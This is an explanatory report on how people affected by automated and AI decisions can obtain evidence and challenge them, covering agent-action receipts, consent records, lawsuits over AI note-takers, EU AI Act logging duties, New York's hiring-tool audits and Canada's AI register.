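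Standards would help, and several have been drafted. The proposals by Farley and Pidlisnyi are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, and that expire after six months. *Vaara Receipt* (2026) is another, for records that tie a decision about an agent's action to the evidence behind it. Farley lists several programs that already produce or use receipts in that format, including some in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The IETF has gone further with one relevant design, publishing *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) as a standards-track document in June. It describes how to log signed statements publicly. It was written for supply chains, but Figuera chose a compatible signature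 format so that Sello could build on it.

### A receipt that the tenant can hold

Zhang's log belongs to the person who runs the agent, and only the agent's owner, here the landlord, can read Sello's receipts. Neither helps the tenant with the wet ceiling.

Take a case where more is at stake for her. She applies for another flat, and the landlord's agent handles the applications. It requests a background report from a screening company, reads it and turns her down. If the screening company uses Sello, it signs a receipt for the request, which she can neither find nor read. Quite a lot would have to change for her to hold a useful copy:

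1. The screening company would need a key for her. The agent's token contains only the landlord's key, and its issuer could not have known who would apply. She could give the company a key when she agrees to the background check. If she gave it to the landlord's agent to pass on, the agent's operator could replace it.
2. The company would have to encrypt the receipt for two readers. Figuera outlines a version of this in which the second reader is a regulator, but has not built it. The same method would work for a tenant.
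3. She would need a way to find it. With the hash of the agent's token, she could see how many other requests the agent had made, though not read them. It would be better to give each application its own reference number, or to send her the receipt directly.
4. The receipt would have to contain something she could use. As it stands, she would learn that the agent had asked for a report and received one. The format has room for extra fields, where the company could list what it reported about her. The hashes would also be useful if she later obtained the full report, because she could check that it was the version the agent had read.
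5. Somebody would have to record the decision. The screening company knows what it sent, but not what the agent made of it.

The last item is the hardest to get because only the landlord's side can supply it. The operator would have to sign a statement such as "rejected on 6 May because the report lists an unpaid court judgment". The operator could lie about the reason, but if she showed that the judgment belonged to someone with the same name, it could not then claim that it had really rejected her because of her income. For many disputes, the signed statement would be more useful than the rest of the list.

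Emailing a tenant a signed statement would also be much simpler. She would not need a public log to stop the operator from editing it, or an encryption key of her own. Not needing a key is an advantage because anyone who loses their Sello key can never read their old receipts again, and people often lose their phones. A log would still help if the operator refused to send her a statement or later disputed when it had sent one.

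Operators may object that a full receipt would reveal confidential details. Farley's format partly addresses this. The operator can arrange the fields of a receipt in a small Merkle tree and sign the root. It can then show the tenant the outcome and the reason, with proofs that they belong to the signed receipt, and withhold the other fields. If she appeals, a reviewer can see the hidden fields and confirm that they have not changed since the day of the decision.

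### Receipts designed for affected people

A few proposals start from the person who receives the decision. *Decision Receipts* (2026) is a demonstration of what residents of Portland, Oregon, might get when an automated system has played a part in a decision by the city. Since 6 March 2026, Portland's rules have required it to disclose its use of AI and to have humans review AI decisions in proportion to the risk. The rules do not settle what a resident should find in the envelope. The demonstration adds a section to the city's ordinary notices that tells the resident:

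1. what has happened to them;
2. whether an automated system was involved, and which one;
3. what it did, and what it was not allowed to do;
4. what information it used, and where that came from;
5. who had the final say;
6. how to correct or challenge the decision.

In the main example, an invented planning case, the city's records listed a house as built in 1923 instead of 1993. The owner saw the date in the answer to the fourth question and had it corrected, and the city then dropped a condition it had attached to its decision. Seeing the date helped the owner in the same way that seeing "1,800" helped the loan applicant. A resident who wants more detail can read which factors counted and by how much, and then a log showing whether a system or a human carried out each step.

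Portland does not use AI to review planning cases, so nobody has tested the notice on a real one. The demonstration also includes a speed-camera fine, which is closer to current practice because the city uses speed cameras and an officer reviews each citation. The design uses no cryptography. The resident has to trust the account the city writes, though it is fairly hard for the city to alter a letter the resident keeps at home. The six answers would fit well in signed receipts, which now tend to be full of hashes that mean nothing to their holders.

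Pinto (2026), in *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions*, tries to prevent some of the problems specific to the sixth answer. In Pinto's example, a platform's agent suspends Alice's account. The agent had valid permission and produced a valid receipt, but neither includes where she can complain, how long she has, or whether complaining will restore her account while she waits. If the platform publishes these terms on a web page, it can change them after suspending her account.

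Pinto would have the platform write the terms down beforehand, sign them and put their hash into the agent's permission, so that any later change could be detected. The body that hears complaints could add its own signature to confirm that it has agreed to hear such cases. Under Pinto's rules, the terms do not count as available if Alice can read them only by logging in to the suspended account, or if her deadline passes before she can first see them.

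Software can check all this, but it cannot tell whether the complaints body is any good. A platform that named its own complaints desk and signed everything properly would meet most of the technical requirements. Pinto's software never labels a body "independent". It reports that the platform chose the body alone, agreed on it with others or had no say, or that the evidence does not show which.

Pidlisnyi's proposal includes an optional "contestability receipt", which records that someone can challenge an action or decision, or has done so, and how the challenge ended. The rejected tenant could use one to prove that she had complained on 9 May and that the landlord had dismissed the complaint the same afternoon. Enough of these receipts might also reveal that a company never upholds complaints. As with the other receipts, the signature would show who made the record, but not whether anyone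 had considered her evidence.

### Proving that the same rule applied to everyone

A receipt covers one person's case, so it does not show that the operator judged her by the same rule as everyone else. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes a way to show this. The operator commits to its rule in advance and later proves that it followed it, without revealing the rule.

For a lender, it could work like this:

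1. Before it takes applications, the lender combines its model and cut-off with a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. This is the commitment. It fixes the rule and keeps it secret.
2. A man applies, and the lender refuses him.
3. The lender produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is "the rule behind the published hash, applied to this application, gives a refusal".
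4. The man checks the proof against the published hash, his application and his result.

To make the proof, the lender's software turns the calculation into a long list of equations. It then shows that the lender has a set of hidden numbers that satisfies all of them. Suppose the man scored 0.82 and the cut-off was 0.80, but a loan officer disliked him and refused him anyway. The lender could not produce a valid proof of the refusal. Nor could it produce one if it had quietly raised the cut-off to 0.85 that morning. Everyone has to see the same published hash, or the lender could commit to a different rule for each applicant. A public log would solve this problem.

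The lender has proved only that it applies its rule consistently. A rule that took 0.10 off every woman's score would pass. So would Robodebt's averaging, which was unlawful but consistent. The proof also doesn't show that the data is correct. If the lender enters debt payments of 1,800 when the true figure is 1,200, it can still prove that it applied the rule correctly to the wrong figure. The applicant would notice the error only if the statement she checks includes that figure.

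A lender could prove more than consistency, for example that changing an applicant's sex never changes the score. But someone first has to define the property exactly, and a rule with that property can still use a postcode or job title as a stand-in.

The work needed to produce a proof depends on the size of the calculation. A loan formula with three items takes little work to prove, but a large language model does billions of calculations for each word it writes. Basu, who argues for simpler receipts, gives figures for two systems. The 2024 system zkLLM was reported to be thousands of times slower than running the model. At 2,000 times slower, an answer that took one second would take more than half an hour to prove. A newer one, zkAgent, published in 2026, needs minutes per query. Proofs of this kind usually also need specialised graphics processors.

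Basu concludes that the method is impractical for a personal assistant, which has to answer within a second or so. That conclusion is less convincing for the decisions discussed here. A landlord can take days to choose a tenant, so a few minutes of computing for each rejected applicant might be acceptable. Basu also objects that the proof confirms only that the model ran as it should, so the output could still contain an invented fact. This objection applies in both settings.

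Because a language model's answers are partly random, a dishonest operator could also run the model on the tenant's application several times, keep a run that rejected her, and give her a valid proof of that run. To prevent this, the operator would have to commit to both the model and the random numbers before seeing her application.

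## Consent records held by the person

Unlike a receipt for an agent's action, a consent record shows what a person allowed the system to do. The organisation that asked for consent usually keeps the only copy, so a patient who ticked a box at a clinic in March may be unable to find out in October what she agreed to.

A consent receipt is an authoritative copy of the consent record that someone else can keep. DPVCG's *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV*, a guide by a community group at the web standards body W3C, compares this to a shop keeping its own record of a sale and giving the customer a till receipt. If the clinic later claimed that the patient had agreed to more, she could produce her copy.

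### Three standards for consent records

Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, published an early design for consent receipts. The draft *Consent Receipt Specification* (Lizar and Turner, 2017) describes the receipt as an organisation's authority to use someone's data, and requires the organisation to give that person the receipt. Kantara's working group approved version 1.1.0 (Lizar and Turner, 2018), and its page points to "many" implementations. DPVCG nevertheless describes issuing consent receipts as relatively new and underused.

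The Kantara design became the basis for ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023, an international technical specification that lists what a consent record should contain. Many organisations already keep such records, because the GDPR requires them to be able to show that a person consented. According to DPVCG, no law requires them to give the person a receipt. The ISO specification requires a receipt to include only its own number and the version of the format, so a clinic could comply by giving a patient a receipt that omits what the patient agreed to.

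IEEE 7012-2025, nicknamed MyTerms, reverses the usual roles by having the person propose the terms. As IEEE (2026) describes it, an independent non-business body keeps a list of standard agreements, much as Creative Commons keeps a list of licences for artists. The person's software points to one or more agreements she would accept, and the website, app or AI agent accepts one of them. Both sides sign it electronically and keep matching records that they can use in a dispute. The standard does not cover bargaining over the wording.

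The engineering body IEEE approved the project in December 2017 and published the standard on 20 January 2026. InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) reports that the standard is meant to replace cookies. The software is at an earlier stage. Curtis's *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (2026), a draft from May that expires on 21 November 2026, proposes how programs would offer, sign and audit these contracts. Businesses also need a reason to accept terms that their customers chose. A website that earns money from tracking has little to gain by signing, unless many customers would otherwise leave or a law requires it to sign.

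### A record for one medical appointment

Suppose a patient in Ireland sees a doctor on 12 October 2026. The doctor asks to use an AI note-taker to draft the medical note, and she agrees. The clinic is the operator, which privacy law calls the controller. An invented company, ScribeCo, provides the note-taker and handles the audio on the clinic's behalf, which makes it a processor. A record based on the ISO fields might look like this:

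| Field | Entry | Does ISO require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 4471 | Yes |
| Person | Patient 20817 | Yes |
| Notice she saw | "AI note-taking", version 3, in English | Yes |
| Purpose | Draft the medical note for this visit | Yes |
| Personal data | Audio, transcript, health details she mentions | Yes |
| Controller | The clinic, with its address and contact details | Yes |
| Third parties that receive the data | None | Yes |
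| Processor | ScribeCo | No |
| Automated processing | Software transcribes and summarises the visit | No |
| Storage | Servers in Ireland, audio deleted after 30 days | Yes |
| How to withdraw | Patient website or reception desk | Yes |
| Jurisdiction | Ireland | Yes |
| Event | Patient gave express consent, 12 October, 10.04 | Yes |
| Valid until | 11 November 2026 | Yes |
| Extra terms | No voiceprint, no training of AI models | No |

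The version of the notice matters because the clinic may rewrite it. If the patient agreed to version 3 and only version 4 mentions training, she can show that nobody asked her about training.

She would probably care most about three of the optional fields. The ISO field for recipients covers only third parties, which excludes processors, so the clinic could truthfully write "none" while ScribeCo holds the audio. The clinic could also leave out the field that would mention automated processing. Only geographic restrictions, such as keeping data inside the EU, have their own field, so the clinic would have to add one, which ISO allows, to promise that nobody will make a voiceprint.

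A record can also meet the ISO specification but lack information that the GDPR requires organisations to keep. DPVCG's comparison lists the legal basis, the source of the data and whether the data belongs to a specially protected category, such as health, as optional under ISO but mandatory under the GDPR.

The clinic needs to ask for consent to training separately. DPVCG warns that a single consent covers every purpose listed under it, so if the clinic put "draft the note" and "improve ScribeCo's products" in one record with one signature, the patient could not accept the first and refuse the second.

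### How withdrawal should travel

The patient changes her mind on 20 October. For her withdrawal to have any effect, it has to reach everyone who has the recording:

1. She withdraws on the clinic's website, using record number 4471.
2. The clinic adds a "withdrawn" event to the record, with the time. It keeps the earlier "given" event, which shows that it had permission to record her on 12 October.
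3. The clinic sends the withdrawal and the record number to ScribeCo.
4. ScribeCo passes them to any supplier that has a copy, such as a company that stores its backups.
5. Each holder deletes the audio and confirms the time of deletion.
6. The clinic sends the patient an updated receipt that lists the confirmations.

The clinic would probably still have to keep the finished medical note, because health services have their own duties to keep records. The receipt should show her this before she consents.

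ISO specifies the fields but not the system that would carry these messages. BSI, the British standards body, says a common format would help when a processor collects consent for a controller, or when one organisation takes over another's database. The new owner could then see that patient 20817 had withdrawn consent. But if somebody copied the audio into another folder without the record number, ScribeCo might not find the copy.

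Withdrawal works least well after a company has trained a model on the recording. During training, each recording slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, and deleting the audio file does not reverse those changes. The surest way to remove the recording's influence is to train the model again without it, which can be very expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to show that these remove all of its influence. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, so a patient who had agreed to training might have no grounds to challenge the existing model.

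A company can avoid much of this by asking separately for consent to training and keeping new recordings out of training for a set period, during which people can withdraw. It can also leave out a withdrawn recording when it trains the next model.

### Consent attached to the data in PegasusAI Studio

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that attaches consent to the data. PegasusAI Studio is a website where scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. Its operators want to study conversations with the agents, but the conversations may contain unpublished research or private details.

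A guided tour asks each user whether the system may keep the text of their conversations, with neither answer selected in advance. Users can change their answer in the settings. The software writes the answer into each piece of a trace, a detailed record of what the user typed and what the agent did. A separate program, the collector, checks the answer when the trace arrives and removes the text unless the user has consented. If the software cannot read the setting, it assumes the user has not consented.

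The collector's second check is useful when a user withdraws consent during a session, because the agent may still be running with its old settings and send the full conversation. The collector is designed to remove the text in that case too, and Studio restarts the agent's software so that the new setting takes effect immediately.

The check protects traces only as they arrive, so if a person withdraws consent, deleting conversations already stored would need a further step. Whatever users choose, Studio always records their activity, such as how many messages they send and which model they use, and what happens after a computation fails. A notice at the end of the tour lists this information.

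Studio's evidence on consent is limited because none of the paper's four research questions tests the consent controls. Also, only the user gives consent. If a scientist pastes a colleague's email into the chat, the scientist's consent covers the colleague's words too. People recorded by AI note-takers are often in the colleague's position.

### Lawsuits over AI note-takers in clinics

Health services have adopted these tools quickly because they save time. The law firm Alston & Bird cites a study in which the tools cut time spent on paperwork by a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, announced in 2024 that its clinicians would use a note-taker from Abridge. Those clinicians include mental health providers, and The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that both patients and practitioners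 have privacy concerns.

*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports the most relevant case for consent records, a lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. Jose Saucedo, a patient, says he learned only from reading his medical notes that a Sharp clinic had recorded his appointment in July 2025. According to the complaint, Abridge's software automatically added statements to patients' notes that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when neither had happened. Saucedo also says the clinic apologised, confirmed that it had recorded him, and told him that the audio could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

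Saucedo filed the lawsuit in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He wants to represent other patients, and the complaint estimates that there are more than 100,000 of them. He is asking for damages, corrections to medical records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. According to ArcaMax, the complaint cites a state law that allows US$5,000 per violation. One violation against each of 100,000 patients would come to US$500 million. Sharp declined to comment. The case was still open in spring 2026, when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered a second lawsuit.

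In that second case, *Washington v. Sutter Health* (2026), three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in a federal court in California on 7 April. They say they did not know an AI system was recording their appointments and sending the audio outside the clinic. Alston & Bird explain that the patients claim the recording itself was the violation, whatever happened to the data afterwards, and that California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. The complaint does not name Abridge as a defendant. Sutter says it evaluates its technology carefully and uses it in line with the law. When Alston & Bird wrote about the case, no court had tested the allegations.

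Two more lawsuits came to light in November 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reports a claim that health providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, describes a case against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A parent says nobody mentioned the note-taker, and the complaint alleges that Abridge used recordings of children's appointments to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Ruehr notes that the maker of the meeting tool Otter.ai faces a similar claim about training on users' conversations.

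If Saucedo's account is right, Sharp had a false consent record for his visit. A copy sent to his phone that afternoon would have let him object while the audio still existed. A signature from his own device would have protected him more, because the note-taking software could not have produced it. If the clinic issued a signed receipt every time a patient agreed, the lack of one would then be evidence that he had not agreed.

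The recording might also settle such a dispute. EMARKETER found that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for requesting consent. If a doctor reads it out after switching on the note-taker, the audio contains the patient's answer. But the patient may be unable to get the audio. *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, from the American Medical Association, reports one of the first US rulings on this. A Washington judge compared such audio to a doctor's handwritten notes and found that patients have no right to it. That ruling does not bind California's courts.

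### Whether consent can bear the weight

Even a genuine consent record may show little more than that someone clicked a button. DPVCG acknowledges that a record cannot by itself establish that consent was valid. The record does not have to show how the organisation presented the choice, so a bright "accept" button with a "refuse" link hidden three screens away could produce the same record as a fairly presented choice. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* goes further and says that "notice and consent" gives people no assurance, because policies are too long to read and companies routinely change them.

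Supporters can answer that a record at least preserves the evidence. If the record identifies the exact version of the notice and the clinic keeps a copy of the screen, a court can judge whether the choice was fair. With MyTerms, a person chooses her terms once and does not have to read a new policy on every website. But she still has little choice if the only clinic nearby rejects her terms.

Consent means less when refusing means losing something a person needs. A patient in pain may agree to anything that gets the appointment started. EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) quotes Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as saying that clinics should ask for consent separately from their other paperwork, ask more than once, and let patients withdraw it. This could work reasonably well for note-takers, because a doctor can type the note instead and,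 if the 2.6-minute figure is typical, a refusal takes little of the clinic's time.

A job applicant who has to accept automated screening has no alternative, and recording her consent does not make it free. EU data protection regulators doubt that employees can usually give their employer valid consent, because of the imbalance of power. It would be better for the law to decide whether and on what conditions employers may use the screening than to rely on the consent of someone who needs the job.

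Many systems do not depend on consent. Robodebt averaged claimants' income without asking them. The GDPR allows automated decisions without consent when a contract requires them or a law authorises them. The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* explains that HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, does not require patients' consent for this kind of processing if the clinic has a suitable contract with the vendor. The patients suing Sutter therefore rely on other laws.

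The ISO format could still be useful in these cases, because its legal-basis field could contain "contract" instead of "consent". A loan applicant would get a record of which data the lender planned to use and who would receive it. But she could not stop the processing by withdrawing consent, because the processing never depended on it.

### Comparing the record with the audit trail

A consent record also cannot show whether anyone followed it. ScribeCo could train on the patient's audio while her copy still reads "no training". To detect this, someone has to compare the record with an audit trail of what ScribeCo did.

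For each action in the trail, the checker asks whether the data, the purpose and the recipient are all within what she allowed. The time *t* of the action also has to satisfy

*t*(given) ≤ *t* < the earlier of *t*(expiry) and *t*(withdrawal).

Suppose the trail for record 4471 contains these entries:

| Audit trail | Consent record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October, 10.02: recording starts | Consent given at 10.04 | Two minutes recorded without consent |
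| 12 October, 10.35: software drafts the note | Purpose is to draft the note | Allowed |
| 15 October, 09.10: audio copied to a training set | No training | Breach |
| 24 October, 14.20: employee plays the audio | Consent withdrawn on 20 October | Breach |
| No deletion by 11 November | Audio deleted after 30 days | Breach, or a missing entry |

Neither document alone would reveal the third or fourth problem. Copying a file is an ordinary event in a log, and is a breach here only because of the terms she agreed to. In the last row, the warning sign is a missing deletion entry. Someone would need to check ScribeCo's servers to find out whether it kept the audio or deleted it without recording the deletion.

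Software could run these checks on every patient's record each night, but only if the two documents use the same terms. If ScribeCo's log described the copy on 15 October as "quality improvement", a program searching for "training" would miss it. DPVCG's shared vocabulary is meant to help by giving each purpose and type of processing a standard name. Each log entry must also include the consent record's number, much as Studio's traces include the user's answer.

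The comparison is reliable only if the trail, which the clinic and ScribeCo keep, is complete and accurate. Even a tamper-evident log may not record an employee copying the audio to a memory stick.

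## The view that regulators and auditors should inspect

Some people think the patient shouldn't have to inspect ScribeCo's system herself, because regulators and professional auditors should inspect AI systems on behalf of everyone affected. Unlike her, an official with a power of entry could enter ScribeCo's offices, search its computers for her recording and question the employee with the memory stick.

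### Why individuals may be the wrong inspectors

Discrimination rarely shows in a single case. Suppose a screening tool passes 50% of male applicants and only 40% of equally qualified women. A rejected woman cannot tell from her own result that the tool favors men, because it also rejected half of them. If she compares results with other applicants, chance variation will hide the difference until she has results for a great many people.

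| Applicants of each sex | Women who pass | Men who pass | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 10 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 10 points | 2.2 points |

The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the gap. Here it is 70/√*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of applicants of each sex. With ten of each, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points or hide one. With 1,000 of each, a 10-point gap is more than four times the standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Usually only the employer, its software supplier or someone who can demand their records has 2,000 results to compare.

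Reading records also takes skill. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU data protection law, says that the average person lacks the time and technical knowledge to follow a technical explanation, so providing the source code would not help. It adds that a technically skilled person, or someone working with a campaign group, might learn more from it.

Edwards and Veale (2017) made the best-known version of this argument in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, shortly before the GDPR took effect. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people rights that most have too little time, money or expertise to use. They also pointed out that data protection rights belong to individuals, while algorithms often harm people as members of a group. They had more hope for duties that apply whether or not anyone complains, such as assessing a system's risks before using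 it.

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argued that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it or having the power to change it. Transparency can also shift the work of finding, interpreting and acting on information onto individuals, and those who can't do this work may be no better off.

Robodebt supports both papers, since only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. A competent inspector could have checked the income averaging once, for everybody. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, did examine the scheme. Its April 2017 report recommended improvements, and the government kept averaging incomes for more than two years afterwards.

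Inspectors can have powers that no individual has. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, sets out the powers of the European Commission's AI Office. For the systems it supervises, such as AI built into the largest online platforms, its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to preserve data, and fine it for each day it refuses to cooperate.

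### What the AI Act makes systems record

The AI Act gives inspectors something to read by requiring audit trails, which it calls logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to cover events that help with three tasks:

- spotting situations in which the system may be dangerous, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
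- the provider's monitoring of the system after selling it;
- the operator's monitoring of the system in use.

Article 12 specifies what the log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a face in a crowd. That log must record when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

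The article doesn't specify whether a lender's scoring model must log the applicant's debts, her score or the cut-off. A regulator might well conclude that a log without them is inadequate. The technical standards that are supposed to supply the detail are late.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs would not be enough even with those items. They usually contain inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who should check the system, or from checks that nobody really carries out. In the loan example, the log might show that the loan officer clicked "agree" at 3.15, but not whether she had opened the file. The paper proposes a minimum record of how people and the system interacted.

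The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Banks must store the logs with the records that financial law requires.

Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. If an employer rejects someone on 10 January 2028 and keeps the log only for that minimum, it could delete the log in July. An applicant who hears in September that others suspect the tool of bias would be too late to see it, and so would an inspector. A more basic problem is that mid-sized companies, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, usually have a record-keeping policy but often cannot show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

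### Who may demand the logs

Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, providers must give a competent authority access to the logs they control if it makes a reasoned request (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Operators must also cooperate with the authorities.

The main inspectors are "market surveillance authorities", the national bodies that enforce rules on products. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, a country's financial supervisor normally inspects AI systems that banks use for lending, and the data protection authority or a similarly independent body inspects those used in policing, migration and the courts.

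These authorities can see a high-risk system's documentation and the data the provider used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests based on the documentation and data have proved insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can also get the documentation they need for their work. After the July amendments, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which may have to get it from the company first. They can still ask the company directly if another law gives them that power.

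The refused applicant has no general right to the log. The lender must tell her that she is subject to a high-risk system, and she may be able to get an explanation under Article 86 or ask for her personal data under the GDPR. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which decides whether to inspect the log, but she may never learn what was in it.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

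| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are part of regulated products, such as lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed |

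The third row may matter most. The exemption depends on when the provider first put that type and model of system on the market, not when a particular customer bought it. If a provider launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027, an employer could buy the same tool in 2030 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs, unless the design had changed significantly. Providers update software often, so many tools will probably lose this exemption, but a provider could argue that retraining a model on newer data does not change its design.

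### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. For the screening tool above, the women's ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so Maria Gonzalez, the 58-year-old engineer in Stewart's example, couldn't use it to learn how the tool treats older applicants.

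Few employers have published the audits and notices about hiring tools that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is ignoring the law or is outside its scope. Employers with bad results also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

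The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published the latest official review of the law's enforcement in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one.

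According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to find breaches when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Job applicants were often unaware of the tools for the same reason. This weakens the case for leaving inspection to officials. If officials wait for complaints, they depend on the people who, on this view, don't need to inspect anything, and those people cannot complain about a tool they have never heard of.

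WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and says companies should expect tougher enforcement. That enforcement may or may not extend to hiring tools.

### Canada's register of government systems

A public register is an easier form of inspection, because the government lists its AI systems and anyone can read the list. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which come from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

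Government staff use 86% of the systems internally, for jobs such as searching documents or writing summaries. About a fifth of the systems are listed as using personal information, and about a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. The entries describe the technology and the time it should save, but rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output, when they may overrule it or how often it is wrong. Das and colleagues conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability".

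One entry in the register describes SSAName3, a tool the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. A traveller whom officers keep stopping could read this entry and suspect that the tool had matched her name with someone else's, but she could not find out from the register whether it had flagged her.

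Das and colleagues studied what departments wrote in the register but did not test the systems, so a department may have good procedures that its entry leaves out. It may also be unfair to expect one register to do everything. Without it, the traveller would not know which system to ask about, and the researchers would have had no entries to examine.

Registers also depend on departments reporting their own systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes the same weakness in New York City, which relies on its agencies to declare the AI tools they use. The city says its March 2026 report documented a record number of tools, but that figure does not measure how many tools agencies left out.

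### Outside evaluation of AI companies

If a powerful AI model might cause a catastrophe, nearly everyone is affected, but no one has an individual file to request or an individual decision to contest. Outside experts seem the obvious people to inspect such a model.

Suppose a company publicly reports that the risk from its model is low, but leaves out some test results because they would help competitors or anyone trying to misuse the model. An outside evaluator who agrees to keep those results secret can check whether they support the company's conclusion, while someone who reads only the public report cannot.

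The public would still have to trust the evaluator's account of the secret results. Unlike a regulator, a private evaluator who works by agreement with the company cannot demand material that the company would rather not share.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, favour outside auditors because they have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff. But they say that audits rarely hold organisations to account, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's results and overlook the organisation around it. They propose interviewing everyone involved, from the organisation's leaders to the communities affected, and comparing each stage of the work with a list of good practices. They tried this on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about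 the method. They found specific problems in both systems, but did not examine whether any housing applicant got a better decision as a result.

The Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), mostly favours expert inspection. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries contributed to it. It calls for independent third parties to have secure access to AI systems, refers to verification by "authorised parties", and makes auditability one of ten principles for managing AI agents.

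The consensus also calls for audit interfaces for end users, so experts would not be the only people able to inspect a system. But the person affected is often not an end user. With such an interface, the landlord who uses the repairs agent could see that it cancelled the plumber. The tenant whose ceiling is leaking does not use the agent, so she could not see this unless the designers had made the interface available to her too.

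### What a finding about a group gives one applicant

Suppose New York's system works perfectly and an auditor publishes the screening tool's ratio of 0.8. Of 1,000 women, 400 passed. If the tool had treated them like the equally qualified men, 500 would have passed, so about 100 of the 600 rejected women lost their place because of the tool. Each rejected woman has roughly a one in six chance of being one of them, but the audit doesn't identify the 100.

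A rejected woman could use the ratio to support a discrimination claim, but she would still need evidence about her own application. If the employer corrected the tool and screened all 600 again, she might not need to bring a claim. An auditor can recommend this, but only someone with more authority can require it.

Officials can sometimes get a remedy for everyone affected without each person filing a claim. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that New York City's new data research division helped recover US$131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers. The dispute was about pay, which is easier to put right than a lost job opportunity because officials can use the records to calculate what the company owes each worker.

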